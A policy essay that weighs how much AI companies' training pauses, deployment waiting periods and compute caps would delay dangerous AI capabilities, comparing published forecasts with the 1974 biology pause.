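In 1974 the feared hazard came from the experiments themselves, so a scientist who waited seven months delayed that hazard by seven months. Dangerous AI capabilities come from several kinds of work, including large training runs, better methods and research done by AI models. If a company stops one of these, the others continue, and the company can use their results when it resumes the work it stopped.

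This is why Lifland estimates that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6 per cent of the pause. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer than the model's figure.

A waiting period slows the research itself. Elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, call it a deployment lag. With a three-month lag, a company must do its AI research with models at least three months old. Research continues because the best model already in use is only slightly worse than the new one. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, give this as the reason waiting gains so little time.

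Besides superintelligence, the estimates use two milestones:

- A Superhuman AI Researcher can fully automate AI research. Lifland and colleagues describe it as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI matches or exceeds the best human experts at virtually all cognitive work, so it could automate nearly all white-collar jobs.

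| Waiting period | Delay to Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Lifland made the estimates for the first two milestones, and Gould and Bostock made those for superintelligence. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but that is weak confirmation because both used the AI Futures Project's model. The later milestones are delayed by more than the waiting period, probably because each new AI model arrives late and is then subject to its own waiting period.

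Actual delays could easily be shorter than estimated if companies don't consistently keep to the waiting period. Anthropic has adopted its 14-day wait only as an experiment, and a company that decided for itself which models "advance the frontier" could exempt many improvements. Lifland's figures for the longer wait are also medians of wide distributions, so the actual delay could be much shorter or longer.

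### How far to trust the model

Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast after METR estimated Anthropic's speed and attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the recent acceleration to AI. They published the revised forecast quickly and warned that it might contain errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change its main conclusions.

Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier post. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that computing power for experiments is a likely driver of the acceleration. Tadepalli also objects to what Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's findings. They treat the step from automated AI research to top-expert AI as one more research milestone. Sceptics think progress would slow at that step, because AI would need slow-to-collect data from fields outside AI research. METR's report covers only the automation of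 AI research, so it can't settle this. The estimates for the two later milestones therefore depend on a more doubtful part of the model than those for the first.

It is also uncertain how strongly AI research done by AI will accelerate itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, writes that progress has already roughly doubled in speed without being held back by a lack of computing power for experiments, which rules out the most pessimistic views of that limit. The limit could still take effect later, though. If it does, there would be less acceleration to slow down, and a waiting period would probably delay AI by less than the model suggests, because access to better AI researchers would matter less.

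A limit on computing power would work better in that situation. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies spend at most 15 per cent of their computing power on making AI more capable, starting in January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly builds better AI, by a year. Independent auditors would check how each company divided its computing power.

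That is far more than any of the waiting periods would achieve, but companies would also have to give up far more. In Larsen and Dean's example, the company starts by spending 64 per cent of its computing power on such research. elifland and romeo think a cap is about as good as a deployment lag or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. The cap would slow research immediately, and the lag would have more effect later.

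### Is six weeks a long time?

Amodei compares Anthropic's six-week delay with the few months that usually separate American companies. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's post, he adds that these companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay would equal half its lead. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would postpone the training further if necessary.

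Lifland judges the delay by how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive, so he and Amodei are measuring different things, but their conclusions are still hard to reconcile. If continuing research makes up for nearly all of a pretraining delay, it should also preserve most of Anthropic's lead, and the company is giving up less than the six-week figure suggests. If the delay does halve Anthropic's lead, it must be slowing the company's progress by much more than two or three days. The most likely explanation is that the loss is mainly commercial, because customers get the next model later while progress inside the company slows only slightly.

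A commenter on StanislavKrym's post adds that OpenAI had to slow down by about the same amount in the autumn because of its own safety problems. If so, Anthropic could wait six weeks without losing much ground to its main rival.

The delay could still be worthwhile for security and alignment, even if it barely affects when dangerous capabilities arrive. A thief who copied a frontier model's weights would give their employer months of progress in a day. Six weeks might be enough to make such a theft much harder, and that benefit would depend on how good the new security was rather than on any change to the timetable.

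### What the time is for

The biologists of 1974 paused for a specific purpose, to prepare for the Asilomar conference. Seven months was enough because scientists could agree on precautions there without learning much more about the hazards. The influenza researchers had a vaguer purpose, and their planned sixty-day pause lasted a year.

Amodei, who saw little use for a pause in 2023, now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" for safety research. He also wants time for the public to debate how society should use AI. Gould and Bostock accept, for the sake of argument, that the extra year or two he hopes for might be enough, but find that his proposals would not provide it. They estimate that a 60-day waiting period would gain about a third of a year.

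Larsen and Dean doubt that even a full year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to put a more durable policy in place, such as an international agreement. That is closer to what the biologists did in 1974, since the pause would have to last only until people agreed on rules, not until scientists solved the underlying problem. But the biologists needed only an agreement that the NIH could turn into conditions for grants. An agreement between the United States and China would not be ready in a year if it took as long as the treaties in the first part of the comparison.

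Lifland thinks researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up the safety research. On that view, Amodei's plan gains too little time for the technical work and would mainly serve as practice and preparation for a longer slowdown.

Companies could also, arguably, do most of the useful work without any delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and making AI more capable. If developing AI at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, then in the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts that chance to 51 per cent. A starting risk of 25 per cent falls to 14 per cent.

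New capabilities arrive on the same dates as before, because the computing power comes only from customers. The rules Gan tested that also cut capability research did at most one percentage point better. The 75 and 25 per cent figures are assumptions, and the result depends on safety research making steady progress when it gets more computing power. Lifland's doubts about how soon researchers can solve alignment are partly doubts about that steady progress. If progress depends on ideas that take years to develop, more computing power won't make up for a lack of time. Gan's model is more convincing as a reason to increase safety research during any pause, since a company that merely waits gains little.

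Others think a full stop could make things worse. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a "blunder" to halt AI progress and then resume it in a worse position. He would rather adjust the speed of development, going faster when security is good and slower when progress threatens to overwhelm institutions. He admits that nobody has yet worked out how to do this and that many of the proposed mechanisms are flawed.

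A company that used up its lead on a pause and then resumed under pressure from a new rival would be in the position Leicht describes. The biologists avoided this in 1975 because they resumed work with better containment and a common set of rules. AI companies would need something comparable by the time they resumed, such as models that are harder to steal, better alignment methods or an agreement that included their rivals.
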